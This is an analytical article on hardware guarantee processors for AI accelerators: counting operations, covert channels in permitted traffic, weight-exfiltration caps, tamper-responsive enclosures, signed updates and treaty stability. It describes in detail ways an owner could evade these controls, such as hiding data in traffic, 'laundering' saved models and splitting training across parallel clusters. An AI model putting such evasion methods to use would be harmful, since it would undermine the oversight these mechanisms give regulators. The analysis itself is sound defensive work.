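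When a finished model leaves the cluster, it can carry a signed certificate with the full log. Someone who later combines it with another model can see which accelerators contributed to both and avoid counting them twice.

### Output that leaves after its log

The log goes out at the start of a message, but the accelerator may keep computing while the rest is being sent. Suppose accelerator A's log shows 2,000 operations when A begins sending a message to B. During the transfer, A performs another 500 operations and puts their results in the second half of the message. B therefore records 2,000 operations for data that took 2,500 to compute.

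Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Saltzer and Schroeder warned of a similar problem with remembered permissions. Here the size of the gap depends on how long a message can stay open. If an owner could keep one open for an hour, an H100 running at its peak eight-bit speed could perform about 7 × 10¹⁸ uncounted operations in that time.

In Petrie and Aarne's repair, the interlock adds an allowance to the count for work that might happen during the transfer. If A's count is 2,000 and the allowance is 500, the log shows 2,500. If A does more than 500 operations before the message ends, the interlock stops the transfer.

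Second, the interlock holds back all incoming data until the outgoing message is complete. Otherwise another accelerator's results could arrive halfway through and influence the rest of the message without appearing in its log.

The allowance does not build up over time, so B's record overstates A's work by at most 500 operations, however many messages A sends. If A has done 2,600 operations when it sends its next message, the log will show 3,100, and B will replace the old 2,500 with that number.

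The second part hurts performance more. Accelerators in a training run often send and receive at the same time, so the interlock would need to store everything that arrived during each outgoing message. Shorter messages would reduce the waiting and the storage, but each one would need its own copy of the log.

Recomputation has the same kind of gap, because the accelerator could change a block of memory after the guarantee processor has verified it but before using it. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the timing of checks would need careful design. Accelerators routinely overlap computation and communication to save time, so preventing this overlap would slow them down.

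### How far the accelerator can be a black box

According to Petrie and Aarne, one benefit of the interlock is that designers could treat the accelerator as a "black box" and would need to know and trust less about how it works inside. This is a fair description of the counting method's communication steps, in which the interlocks create the session identifiers, attach the logs and merge them without help from the accelerator.

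The method starts from each interlock's count of its own accelerator's operations. Petrie and Aarne assume the interlock can keep this count up to date, and suggest performance counters, the kernels or power use as possible sources. The first two require trust in the accelerator, and power use is too imprecise. Recomputation does not remove the problem either, because it cannot find undeclared work. To match the accelerator's answers exactly, the guarantee processor also has to know how the accelerator's circuits round numbers.

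A clock would give the guard a count that requires no trust in the accelerator, as with the sealed rack, and the rest of the counting method would work unchanged. But the count would have to be calculated as if the chip always ran at full speed. Donaghy and colleagues measured 27% to 40% of theoretical speed with standard software, and at those speeds the count would be about 2.5 to 3.8 times too high. A developer's count would reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations when the chips had done only about 3 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵. Without information about which number format the accelerator was using, the guard would have to use the speed of the fastest one, which would double the overcount on an H100.

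A developer might offer its compute graph to get a more accurate count, but recomputing parts of the graph would only confirm that the accelerator had done at least the declared work. Enforcing a limit requires evidence that it did no more than that, and was idle or waiting for the rest of the time. The guard's best independent source of that evidence is probably the power sensor.

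## Hidden communication over permitted connections

A guard on every connection can block messages that break the rules, but an owner can hide forbidden information inside permitted messages. If two accelerators are allowed to exchange results, the guard can check a message's sender and size but may not know everything it contains. Guarding more connections does not help, because the hidden information travels over a connection that has to stay open.

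### The confinement problem

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) described the difficulty a year after Anderson's report. A customer wants to run someone else's program on private data without the program sending any of that data to the program's owner. Access controls can keep the program out of other files, but the owner still has to receive a bill, and the program can encode private data in it. Lampson thought that a strict format for bills could cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would need much more drastic measures. He also noted that customers have evidence when a program gives wrong answers but generally have none when it leaks their data.

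Lampson called a program's bill for its services a legitimate channel. He reserved the term "covert channel" for things never meant to carry information, such as the load a program puts on the machine. The US government later used the term for any channel that a program can exploit to move information against the rules. An accelerator's permitted traffic is mostly like the bill, because its messages are meant to be sent but may carry extra information.

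Lampson's full remedy, masking, was to let the customer determine everything that goes into these channels. For example, the program's owner could publish its charges so that the customer could calculate the bill. A guarantee processor could do this for an accelerator only by computing every message itself, which would take another accelerator. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

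US evaluators accepted slow covert channels instead of requiring that every channel be closed. Steven Lipner, who later led Digital's work on its VAX kernel, had replied to Lampson in 1975 that closing covert channels seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty", according to lecture slides from Purdue University. The Department of Defense's 1985 criteria included a chapter titled *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. It classed anything above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and accepted channels below one bit per second in most settings. Wherever possible, the trusted computing base was supposed to be able to record the use of any channel that could exceed one bit in ten seconds.

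The current US catalogue of security controls also includes a control, listed in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, that requires organisations to identify possible covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. An optional addition, which Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* reproduces, requires them to reduce that bandwidth to a value they choose. The catalogue's standard baselines, including the highest, all omit the control.

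### Why accelerator traffic is a hard case

A hidden channel carrying 100 bits per second would leak a 256-bit cryptographic key in under three seconds, and would take about 2,500 years to leak a terabyte, enough for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. So a leak that would have disqualified a computer holding military secrets in 1985 hardly matters for model weights. But a modern network card carries 100 gigabytes per second, about eight billion times as much, so an owner could hide far more than the 1985 limit and still use a tiny share of the traffic.

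Such a share is hard to notice because accelerators mostly exchange long arrays of numbers, which have no grammar or spelling to check. Text is also hard to screen. Rinberg and colleagues describe filters that flag AI-written messages with long strings of digits or improbable wording, but point out that a capable attacker can produce messages that pass. Even without a hidden message, the last digits of numerical results can look random and sometimes differ between chips. The owner may also encrypt data before it reaches the guard, perhaps to protect trade secrets, and encrypted data looks random throughout. The owner controls both ends of the connection, so it can set up a shared code beforehand.

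Suppose that an owner hides information in 0.01% of a network card's traffic. That is

$$100\ \text{GB/s}\times 0.0001 = 10\ \text{MB/s}$$

and a terabyte takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

| Hidden share of 100 GB/s | Rate | Time to move a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 GB/s | 17 minutes |
| 0.01% | 10 MB/s | 28 hours |
| 0.0001% | 100 kB/s | 116 days |

These times are for one card. An owner who used all 72 cards in a Blackwell rack could cut 28 hours to 23 minutes. A limit on leakage therefore has to cover the whole cluster.

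### Results disguised as outside data

Hidden content does not affect the operation count while data stays among guarded accelerators, because each message includes the log. The count fails when results come back without their log.

A developer who reloads a saved model is supposed to present its signed certificate so that the count continues. A dishonest developer could instead discard the certificate, restart the accelerators to reset their counts to zero, and load the saved model as "training data". Petrie and Aarne call this "laundering". Two clusters running at the same time could do something similar by passing each other results that appear to come from users.

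A guard cannot block all outside data, because training requires text and images and a deployed model has to receive its users' questions. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring an audited explanation for outside data, admitting only small amounts without one, or delaying the data.

The guard computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the incoming data, and logs it with the amount of data. An auditor inspects the same data, perhaps by checking the sources of random samples, and signs a statement that includes the data's hash and says that people produced it. Anyone can then check that the auditor's hash matches the one in the log. This should work well for a public archive, which the auditor can compare with the original. Private data may have no outside original, so hidden results would be harder to find. Text written by another model would fail a test of human origin even when the developer is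 honest, and it would need its own log because producing it took computation. The auditor also has to see the training data, which developers may not want to share.

A cap on unexplained data requires less trust, since the guard only has to count bytes. Each interlock logs the unexplained data it admits, so small amounts cannot add up to a large one unnoticed. If a terabyte should take at least 90 days to enter, the whole cluster could admit about 130 kilobytes per second, or about 32 four-kilobyte user questions per second. That would be too little for a popular chatbot but might suit a cluster that only trains models on audited data.

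An enforced delay lets in uninspected data if it is old enough. Either an auditor confirms having seen the data's hash some months earlier, or the hash appears in the history of a public blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. Nobody can compute the hash of data that does not yet exist, so an old hash shows that the data is not the output of a recent run.

Petrie and Aarne think that a delay of a few seconds might be enough to hinder clusters that are secretly working in parallel. The interlock could impose this delay by buffering the data. Five seconds of traffic at 100 GB/s would need a 500-gigabyte buffer, but training text arrives far more slowly. The 9 terabytes that one Vera Rubin rack might read in a month would arrive at about 3.5 megabytes per second, so five seconds' worth is less than 20 megabytes.

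### Ten runs and nine waits

Petrie and Aarne give an example in which devices halt after 10²⁶ operations and outside data must be three months old. To reach 10²⁷ operations, an owner has to continue from one run to the next, which they estimate takes 10 restarts and at least 30 months. However, ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so the waiting comes to 27 months. A wait before the first run would bring the total to 30, but the owner could have registered the first batch of training data long before.

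The runs themselves also take time. If each takes $T$ months, the total is

$$10T + 9\times3\ \text{months}$$

| Time for each run of 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ without the delay | 10²⁷ with the delay | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1 month | 28 months | 28 times |
| 1 month | 10 months | 37 months | 3.7 times |
| 3 months | 30 months | 57 months | 1.9 times |

Finishing a run in a month would take about 77 Vera Rubin racks running eight-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. The delay slows the best-equipped owners most, which is probably what a regulator would want. They can keep their chips busy by training other models while one is delayed.

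The 27 months apply only if each run has to continue from the one before. Nine clusters could instead spend 10²⁶ operations each producing training material at the same time, wait three months, and give it all to a tenth run. If each run takes a month, a model built with about 10²⁷ operations would be ready in five months. It might be less capable than a model from one long run, but the owner would still have broken the limit on operations. Adding a few seconds of delay would not prevent this, because the nine clusters don't need to communicate while they work.

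### Limits on what may leave

AI companies have begun to use similar arithmetic to prevent theft of model weights. They limit outgoing data, and the owner wants the limit to work.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, describes preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights. The weights are a very large file, so stealing them can create unusual traffic that security systems may be able to block. Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed.

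*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for withstanding the most capable states, calls for hardware to cap how much data can leave "weight enclaves", the isolated systems that hold the most sensitive models. The cap is meant to hold even if nobody detects the theft. This approach assumes that a model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and the standard calls for other controls where it isn't. One way to save bandwidth is to remove a model's written-out reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary.

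Their cap also restricts legitimate work. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and anything too large for the cap must be moved on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training one model across several sites may become infeasible. They speculate that separate sites could run reinforcement learning and exchange updates on physical media once a day.

Shorter outputs would allow a tighter cap. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues asked a model to rewrite its answers briefly and then compressed the result, reducing them to about 3% of their original size (*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, 2026). If quality held up, a company could send the same number of answers under a cap roughly 30 times stricter. Attackers can use compression too, so *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recommends limiting transfers between internal components as well as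 uploads.

Checking the outputs can reduce the hidden share further. The fixed-seed check that Rinberg and colleagues proposed in 2025 is close to Lampson's masking, because it leaves a dishonest server little choice in what it sends. In their tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the check limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of the traffic. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. They give the traffic as 1,000 "Gb" a day, which must mean gigabytes for the one-day figure to be right.

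Caps protect weights because weights are large, but they do little to stop someone from using a model to answer a few forbidden questions. In the 2026 compression experiments, a small model sent a larger one ten yes/no questions about each problem the small model had got wrong, so the larger model's answers took only ten bits per problem. On problems the larger model could solve, the small model then corrected between 7% and 72% of its mistakes, depending on the test. Much of the gain came from trying again. On one set of school maths problems, the small model corrected 23% with the larger model's help and 19% when it answered its own questions.

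### Rules that survive a leak

How much a hidden 10 megabytes per second matters depends on how much data someone has to move to break the rule.

| Rule | What has to get through | Effect of the leak |
|---|---|---|
| No more than a set number of accelerators may train together | large results after every training step | the rule mostly holds |
| No model may use more than a set number of operations | one saved model | a terabyte model gets through in 28 hours |
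| The weights must stay inside | the weights | the same |
| Two clusters must not communicate | any message | the rule fails immediately |
| Nobody may ask for forbidden help | a question and an answer | the rule fails immediately |

The limit on cluster size holds up best because ordinary training exchanges results every few seconds or minutes, and would be impractically slow if each exchange took 28 hours. It would be less secure against training methods that exchange results only once a day. The limit on operations can still work if auditing, caps or delays keep the saved model from being brought back without its earlier operations being counted, though the parallel clusters show that a delay alone is not enough.

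A cap on data also covers only the connections that the guard monitors. Computers leak information through timing, power use and radio emissions, which someone nearby may be able to pick up. Thiergart and colleagues address emissions mainly through construction, using shielded racks and conditioned power in facilities built to the US government's standards for handling secret intelligence. These measures protect an owner from outsiders but would do much less to stop an owner who puts a receiver inside the shielding.

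## Tamperproofness when the chip's owner may be the attacker

Anderson could leave physical tampering to the building's guards because the Air Force owned both the computer and the building. An AI company or state that owns guarded accelerators also owns the building they are in, employs the technicians, and can take a chip to a laboratory. A guarantee processor therefore has to withstand physical attacks by its owner as well as hostile programs.

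Tampering can come from the owner, the accelerator or an update. The owner can open the hardware. The accelerator, which the design treats as hostile, sits inside the same enclosure as the guarantee processor and may share memory or power with it. The guarantee processor also accepts new code, because the people who set the rules want to be able to change them. An enclosure helps against the owner's tools but not against a hostile accelerator or a bad update.

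### Seals, sensors and self-destruction

A tamper-evident enclosure shows marks after someone opens it. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing methods that inspectors use for nuclear material, such as seals and the round-the-clock cameras that data centres typically already have. They estimate that adapting these methods would take 2 to 10 person-years. Attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doing so undetected across a large share of a data centre's chips would be much harder.

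Seals only work if someone checks them. If inspectors examine a random 1% of an owner's devices, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one altered device if there are 300, but only a 1% chance if there is just one. To support inspections, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that devices log when they are switched off and that owners have to explain the gaps. Owners would also send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, so that nobody could report a chip as broken and then secretly modify it.

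A tamper-responsive enclosure detects a break-in as it happens. A fine conductor winds through the walls, and a circuit constantly measures its resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts it. Other sensors look for radiation, lasers, odd voltages and rapid changes in temperature. A battery keeps them running when the owner unplugs the machine, and in the design that Petrie and colleagues described in 2024, losing the battery also counts as tampering. When a sensor trips, the device wipes its secret keys.

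A physically unclonable function (PUF) can provide some tamper protection without a battery. It derives a secret key from small physical irregularities that nobody can reproduce, such as variations in the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall. The device measures the mesh again whenever it needs the key. Damage to the mesh changes the measurements, so the key is lost and the device can no longer sign certificates or decrypt its data. However, generating the key may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in roughly a millisecond.

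Losing a key doesn't stop an accelerator from computing. Designers could encrypt the accelerator's firmware so that the chip can't start without the key, but Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who obtained the decrypted firmware once could unlock every device. One rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it.

An owner who wants to escape a limit on future use needs the chip and not its secrets, so the enclosure has to destroy the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

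- Capacitors, charged during normal operation, can send a destructive voltage through the chip. Designers could add them without changing the main die.
- Antifuses are tiny switches that a high voltage closes permanently. Designers would spread thousands or millions of them through the accelerator and make its circuits depend on them.
- Nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could destroy the chip's surface. It is the most experimental option, and in 2024 Petrie and colleagues noted that it might complicate manufacturing and create safety hazards.

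Antifuses look like the strongest choice, but they have to be part of the accelerator from the start. They also require trust in the accelerator's designer, because outsiders cannot easily check that setting the antifuses disables a proprietary chip. Capacitors avoid this problem and suit existing chips better.

| Enclosure | After a break-in | Use it suffices for, if it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
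| Tamper-evident | visible damage | reporting past use, with inspections | the accelerator still runs |
| PUF in the wall | keys are lost | reporting past use; protecting stored data | slow, and the accelerator may still run |
| Tamper-responsive, erases secrets | keys and data are gone almost at once | protecting model weights | the accelerator may still run |
| Tamper-responsive, disables the chip | the accelerator is useless | limiting future use | a false alarm destroys a working accelerator |

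Even for reporting past use, it is better if the enclosure erases the signing key when opened. Otherwise, someone could open one device, copy its key, and forge certificates until an inspector found the damage.

### The record of sealed processors

Companies have sold small processors in tamper-responsive enclosures for decades, mostly to protect cryptographic keys. The US standard for such devices, FIPS 140, has four levels, and level 4 demands the strongest physical protection. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, had a level 4 rating.

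Nobody has publicly broken these four devices, but that is only modest evidence of their strength because the makers publish little about how the protection works. Petrie and Aarne explain that hardware security favours the attacker more than cryptography does, so makers often rely on secrecy. A guarantee processor that rival states have to trust could not rely on secrecy in the same way, since the states would want to examine the design.

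A team at the University of Cambridge extracted a key from an older IBM device, the 4758, whose hardware had earned the top rating of its day. The team exploited a flaw in the commands that the device's software accepted, without opening the case. The enclosure apparently worked as intended, but it could not protect the key from a software flaw. A guarantee processor would be exposed to the same kind of failure.

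Petrie and Aarne have become more pessimistic about resisting physical attacks. In the 2024 report, they and their co-authors were unsure whether states could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, they thought states "can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures", though they could not estimate the cost per device. They also mention rumours that the US government has more advanced enclosures, but a rival state would have no reason to trust them.

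In 2025, academic researchers used physical access and inexpensive equipment to defeat the security features of current Intel and AMD server processors. The attacks show how weak today's ordinary protections are against an owner. They provide little evidence about level 4 devices, because the Intel and AMD processors have no tamper-responsive enclosure.

Dalrymple thinks a sufficiently capable defender of software "just wins" by proving that the code has no exploitable bugs, but he is less sure that anyone can secure hardware against physical attack. He is still hopeful because any attack has to cross a surface, so designers should be able to list every way in or out, put sensors on each, and mask leaks with electromagnetic and ultrasonic noise. This may be true in principle, but nobody can prove that such a list is complete.

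Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could design the enclosures for each other's chips, so that each designer wants its enclosure to be hard to defeat. Another option is to nest enclosures from different blocs inside one another, though this would add cost and make the accelerator harder to cool.

### Getting the heat out

An enclosure for an AI accelerator has to remove far more heat than one for a cryptographic processor. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. An enclosure around 72 of these chips would have to remove about 86 kilowatts from the accelerators alone, through a boundary meant to block everything else.

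The simplest design puts a solid wall between the chip and its cooling system. In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues calculated how much hotter the chip would get behind two centimetres of copper, assuming 700 watts from a chip of 820 square millimetres. The temperature difference across the wall is the heat per unit area multiplied by the thickness and divided by copper's conductivity:

$$\frac{700}{820\times10^{-6}}\times\frac{0.02}{401}\approx 42\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

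If the outside of the copper stays at 20°C, the chip reaches 62°C. At 1,200 watts through the same area, the chip reaches 93°C, which is 73°C hotter than the outside. Blackwell has two dies, which roughly doubles the area and reduces the difference to about 37°C. A real wall would also need a layer of sensors, which would probably conduct heat less well than copper, and keeping the wall's outer face at 20°C would take powerful cooling.

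Alternatively, the cooling could happen inside the enclosure. Coolant pipes could pass through the wall, but each opening would need its own protection. Petrie and Aarne suggest a closed loop of liquid inside that passes its heat to a second loop at the boundary. For air cooling, they suggest a metallised foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path for a tool. Radio measurements would detect changes in the foam's shape.

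Heat may also interfere with the tamper sensors. Accelerators get much hotter than cryptographic processors, so the sensors may need different calibration. Sensors that are too sensitive might destroy a working chip on a hot day or during a demanding job, but making them less sensitive lets an attacker do more without triggering them.

### A fault a month

An enclosure that nobody may open is a problem when the hardware inside it breaks. If hardware caused 78% of all 466 interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, there were about 363 hardware faults in 54 days on 16,000 accelerators, so a group of $N$ accelerators would expect

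$$\frac{363}{54\times16{,}000}\times N\approx 0.00042\,N\ \text{faults per day}$$

This is an upper bound on the hardware faults that stopped the run, because some of the 466 interruptions were planned.

| Accelerators in one enclosure | Average time between faults | Faults in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 years | 0.5 |
| 4 (one compute tray) | 20 months | 1.8 |
| 72 (one rack) | 33 days | 33 |

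Sealing each accelerator separately largely solves the maintenance problem, because technicians could swap a faulty unit much as they do now (Petrie et al., 2024). But such enclosures take longer to design, and the fast links between accelerators would cross the guarded boundary.

Whether a rack can stay sealed depends on how many faults a restart can fix. If all 33 faults in the table required a technician, sealing the rack would be impractical. If one in ten permanently disabled an accelerator, the rack would lose about three accelerators in three years, and six spares would be enough about 95% of the time, assuming that faults occur independently. Switches, pumps and the guarantee processor would need their own spares. Petrie and Aarne write that what maintenance accelerators need, and how far it could realistically be reduced, still needs investigation.

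### An enemy inside the enclosure

In Saltzer and Schroeder's machine, the supervisor kept its table in memory that other programs could not reach. A guarantee processor needs the same separation from the accelerator, but the two chips have to be close together and exchange a lot of data.

Memory is the most obvious place where the accelerator could interfere with the guarantee processor. If the guarantee processor kept its logs where the accelerator could write, the accelerator could erase the record of its own activity. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to have enough storage for months of logs. It could keep the logs in a large, partly trusted store and detect changes to them by keeping a hash in a small amount of secure memory.

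Separate storage is not enough to protect the guarantee processor, which also has to read data from the accelerator's memory and links. An attacker who controls the accelerator chooses that data, and could use it to exploit a bug in the code that reads it. Limiting the number of formats the guarantee processor has to parse reduces the opportunities for this attack.

A brief disturbance in a processor's power supply can make it skip or miscalculate a step. An accelerator whose power use swings by hundreds of watts might cause such disturbances if it shares a supply with the guarantee processor. A common defence is to repeat important steps and compare the answers, and another option is to run the same instructions on two or three processors in parallel. The guarantee processor's power use and timing can also reveal its secrets, so Petrie and Aarne want cryptographic hardware designed to prevent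 this.

An attacker could also use the accelerator to trigger the enclosure's defences. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues listed a requirement that nobody be able to maliciously set off the tamper response at scale. If a particular workload could heat the chip in a way that resembled tampering, someone who got that workload onto a rival's machines could destroy them all without physical access.

Some proposed checks would have to run partly on the accelerator. An AI model might be the best way to tell whether a workload breaks the rules, but a small guarantee processor may not be able to run a large model. Petrie and colleagues suggested running the model on the accelerator and having the guarantee processor randomly recheck some of the steps. The suspected chip would then do most of the computation used to check its own workload, so the recheck would have to be very reliable.

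### Updates as authorised alteration

Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism. Because flexHEG requires that the right people be able to rewrite it, the tamperproofness of a guarantee processor depends on who can sign an update as well as on the hardware.

Petrie and Aarne propose a *k* of *n* rule for updates. Each device stores the public keys of *n* authorised parties. When an update arrives, the device computes a hash of the new code and checks each signature against it. It ignores signatures from anyone else and repeat signatures from the same party, and installs the update once it has counted *k* valid ones. With *n* = 5 and *k* = 3, an attacker who stole two parties' keys couldn't install an update, and three parties would have to refuse to sign to block one.

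If an update needs signatures from *k* of *n* signatories, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals block it. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few.) A high *k* protects owners from abuse but makes it easier to block urgent repairs. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest different thresholds for different changes, such as a supermajority for replacing the whole system and fewer signatures for adjusting a number within an agreed range. An update can also change the list of signatories or the threshold itself, so whoever controls one successful update may control all later ones.

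Aarne and Petrie think major states would insist on a veto. If every approver must sign, nobody can impose rules on an unwilling state, but the most risk-tolerant approver effectively decides how strict the rules can be.

Expiring licences make owners install the updates, and rollback protection stops them from reinstalling an earlier version. Dalrymple suggests that devices could receive new rules as often as every ten minutes, so that the authorities could respond to an emergency. Isolated data centres could receive the rules through a data diode, a connection that physically carries data in only one direction.

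If the device measures a licence's duration by counting the accelerator's operating cycles instead of elapsed time, an owner could leave chips idle and save up permission to use them later. A real-time clock avoids this but needs a protected battery, which a tamper-responsive enclosure would already have.

Expiry creates a new danger, because whoever can withhold a signature can stop the chips. Aarne and Petrie describe an approver that bypasses the guard on its own accelerators and then refuses to sign updates for anyone else. Its rivals' chips would lock down while its own kept working. To prevent this, the system could let fewer approvers extend the current rules than an update requires. But an approver could then agree to stricter rules in public, secretly sign an extension of the old ones, and keep using them in some of its data centres.

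Aarne and Petrie suggest storing each approver's signing key in a guarantee processor that numbers every signature, so that an approver could not sign two conflicting updates undetected. They leave the details to further research. Losing keys is also dangerous, because every device would eventually stop if too many approvers lost theirs.

### A fallback that nobody can repair

Another protection against abuse is a baseline, a set of minimal rules that owners can return to whatever the approvers decide. The rules might include a limit on cluster size. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights for computation. A baseline would also make licence expiry less worrying, since a device without a current licence would slow down instead of stopping.

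The baseline protects owners only if nobody can revoke it, but then nobody can fix it without the owners' cooperation. Suppose a researcher finds a bug in the baseline's cluster limit that lets any number of accelerators work together, and the approvers publish a fix. An owner who wants to exploit the bug can decline to install the fix, let the licence run out and wait for the device to return to the baseline. The owner can then build a cluster of any size without tampering with the device.

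Choosing the limit is also hard. Petrie and Aarne point out that a generous baseline leaves little for the approvers to govern, while a very strict one is nearly the same as having no baseline. Aarne and Petrie expect baselines to be technically very difficult for early devices. They also consider a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. It has the same flaw, because nobody can make owners install a repair that removes something they could do before.

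A baseline small enough to verify completely might be safe to make permanent. A rule based on how many devices a guarantee processor shares keys with is a much better candidate than a rule about an AI model's purpose. Even then, a proof about the code would not cover an attack on the hardware that runs it.

### Is it enough to make cheating expensive?

One reply to worries about state attackers is Petrie and Aarne's modest standard, which is that bypassing the guarantee processor should not be worthwhile for most actors.

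How well a tamperproof enclosure works depends on how many chips the attacker needs and how many people it can assign. Suppose that defeating one enclosure takes a specialist a week. A secret team of five would need about eight years to do this for 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used to train V3. A state that had openly left a treaty could assign 2,000 specialists and finish in about a week.

The cost argument also assumes that each additional chip costs about as much to attack as the last. This may hold for physical attacks, at least until the attacker automates them. It does not hold for a flaw in the guarantee processor's code, because the attacker pays to find the flaw only once and can then reuse it on other chips for almost nothing.

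Petrie and Aarne offer the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for imperfect verification that still made cheating harder. This is a strange choice because the convention has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining.

Aarne and Petrie's own model shows a less obvious problem. Two states have agreed to limit AI development, and each considers whether to cheat. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of them. Winning an unrestricted race is worth $W$, losing it is worth nothing, and there is a chance $d$ that the race ends in a catastrophe for both. If the state that cheats first wins with probability $p$, then cheating does not pay as long as

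$$W(1-d)\,p<1$$

Aarne and Petrie suggest $W$ = 1.5 and $d$ = 0.1 as reasonable values, which makes the agreement stable if $p$ is below 0.74.

| Agreement | Cheater's chance of winning, *p* | Value of cheating | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices report violations and the other side reacts quickly | 0.5 | 0.68 | yes |
| Devices enforce limits, and one side has found a way round them | 0.9 | 1.22 | no |

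The values of $p$ are illustrative, though Aarne and Petrie expect $p$ to stay near 0.5 when violations are quickly detected and to be higher when devices enforce the rules. Under enforcement, the rival's chips still obey the limits after the cheater's have stopped, so a secret way around the guard becomes more valuable as the guard works better on everyone else's chips. Agreements that only provide for reporting violations have the opposite weakness, because they leave all the chips unrestricted and a collapse could start a very fast race.

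The model is crude, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. For example, it treats being defeated by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. The result also changes a lot with $W$, the value of winning. If $W$ is 2 and the chance of catastrophe stays at 0.1, the agreement is stable only when $p$ is below 0.56. Still, the model gives a good reason not to judge an enforcement device by the average cost of defeating it. One state with an unusually cheap method could destabilize the agreement, even if every other state found cheating too expensive.

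## Keeping the guarantee processor small enough to verify

The easiest way to bypass a guarantee processor may be through a flaw in its code, because an owner who finds one can exploit it on every chip. Anderson's answer to such flaws was to keep the checking mechanism small enough to analyse completely. Similar ideas were already circulating when he wrote. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes a 1967 conference talk in which Bernard Peters of the US National Security Agency said that only "a few well-tested units" of code should have unrestricted access to memory. Peters was discussing an operating system that kept users apart, whereas a guarantee processor has many more duties.

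### Which duties are hard to check

Petrie and Aarne want a device that can run general-purpose logic, accept new rules, encrypt 800 gigabits per second, read the accelerator's memory and recheck about 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's work. The device also needs a clock, a random number generator, public-key cryptography and a secure way to start up. For some checks, a language model might read the accelerator's logs.

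A demanding task such as high-speed encryption can still be easy to verify. AES-GCM has a fixed public definition, so engineers can check a circuit against it once, and making the circuit faster mostly means adding copies of the same block. The most dangerous mistake is to reuse a nonce, a number that must be different for every message encrypted under the same key, because a single repeat can reveal secret key material. At 800 gigabits per second, with 4-kilobyte messages, the device would use about 24 million nonces a second. A 32-bit counter would start repeating within three minutes, while a counter of 96 bits, the usual length, would never run out in practice. Engineers would also have to prove that a power cut cannot reset the counter unless the key also changes.

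Recomputation needs far more hardware. Even for the older H100, matching 1/192 of the chip's speed takes about 10 trillion eight-bit operations per second. But most of that hardware would be identical multipliers, which suits the 1985 criteria because they emphasise simple organisation over small size. It is harder to match the accelerator's rounding, which changes between chip generations.

| Duty | Does the task stay the same? | Can people analyse it completely? |
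|---|---|---|
| Encrypting traffic | yes | yes |
| Reading accelerator memory | mostly, though data formats change | yes, if there are few formats |
| Recomputing results | until the next accelerator generation | probably, one generation at a time |
| Running updatable rules | no | only the version they analysed |
| Classifying workloads with a language model | no | no |

Updatable rules violate the size requirement because the device's size can change after it is finished. People can verify the processor that runs the rules, but that doesn't show whether next year's rules contain a mistake.

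A language model is even harder to verify, because nobody can write down exactly what it should do with every possible log, let alone prove that it does so. It may not be very capable either, because it has to be small enough to keep up with the log. If each accelerator produces 10 kilobytes of log per second, and a token is four bytes, the model would have to read 2,500 tokens per second. Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a guarantee processor doing 10 trillion operations per second could run a model of at most 2 billion parameters at that speed, and a model that large would leave no capacity for recomputation.

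### What complete analysis took for seL4

The best-known example of completely analysed system software is seL4. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls what each can access, so its job is close to that of a reference monitor. The developers wrote a formal specification of its behaviour and proved that the C code follows it, with a computer checking each step of the proof.

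The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it. The proof covers 7,500 of the C lines and is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line it covers. Design, coding and proof together took about 25 person-years, including research and tools that later projects could reuse.

Before the developers began verifying the C code in earnest, student projects and an adaptation to another type of processor had exposed 16 defects. The proof exposed another 144, many of them simple mistakes such as typos.

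The seL4 figures give a very rough estimate of the work needed to verify a guarantee processor's software. The seL4 proof took about nine times as much work as designing and writing the kernel, and the developers expected that ratio to fall to about three for a second kernel of the same kind. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the language for describing workloads, the system for checking those descriptions and the basic rules would take about 24 person-years, and they do not mention a formal proof. At those ratios, proving that software correct would take another 70 to 220 person-years, a large amount of work that a government could pay for if it wanted the result.

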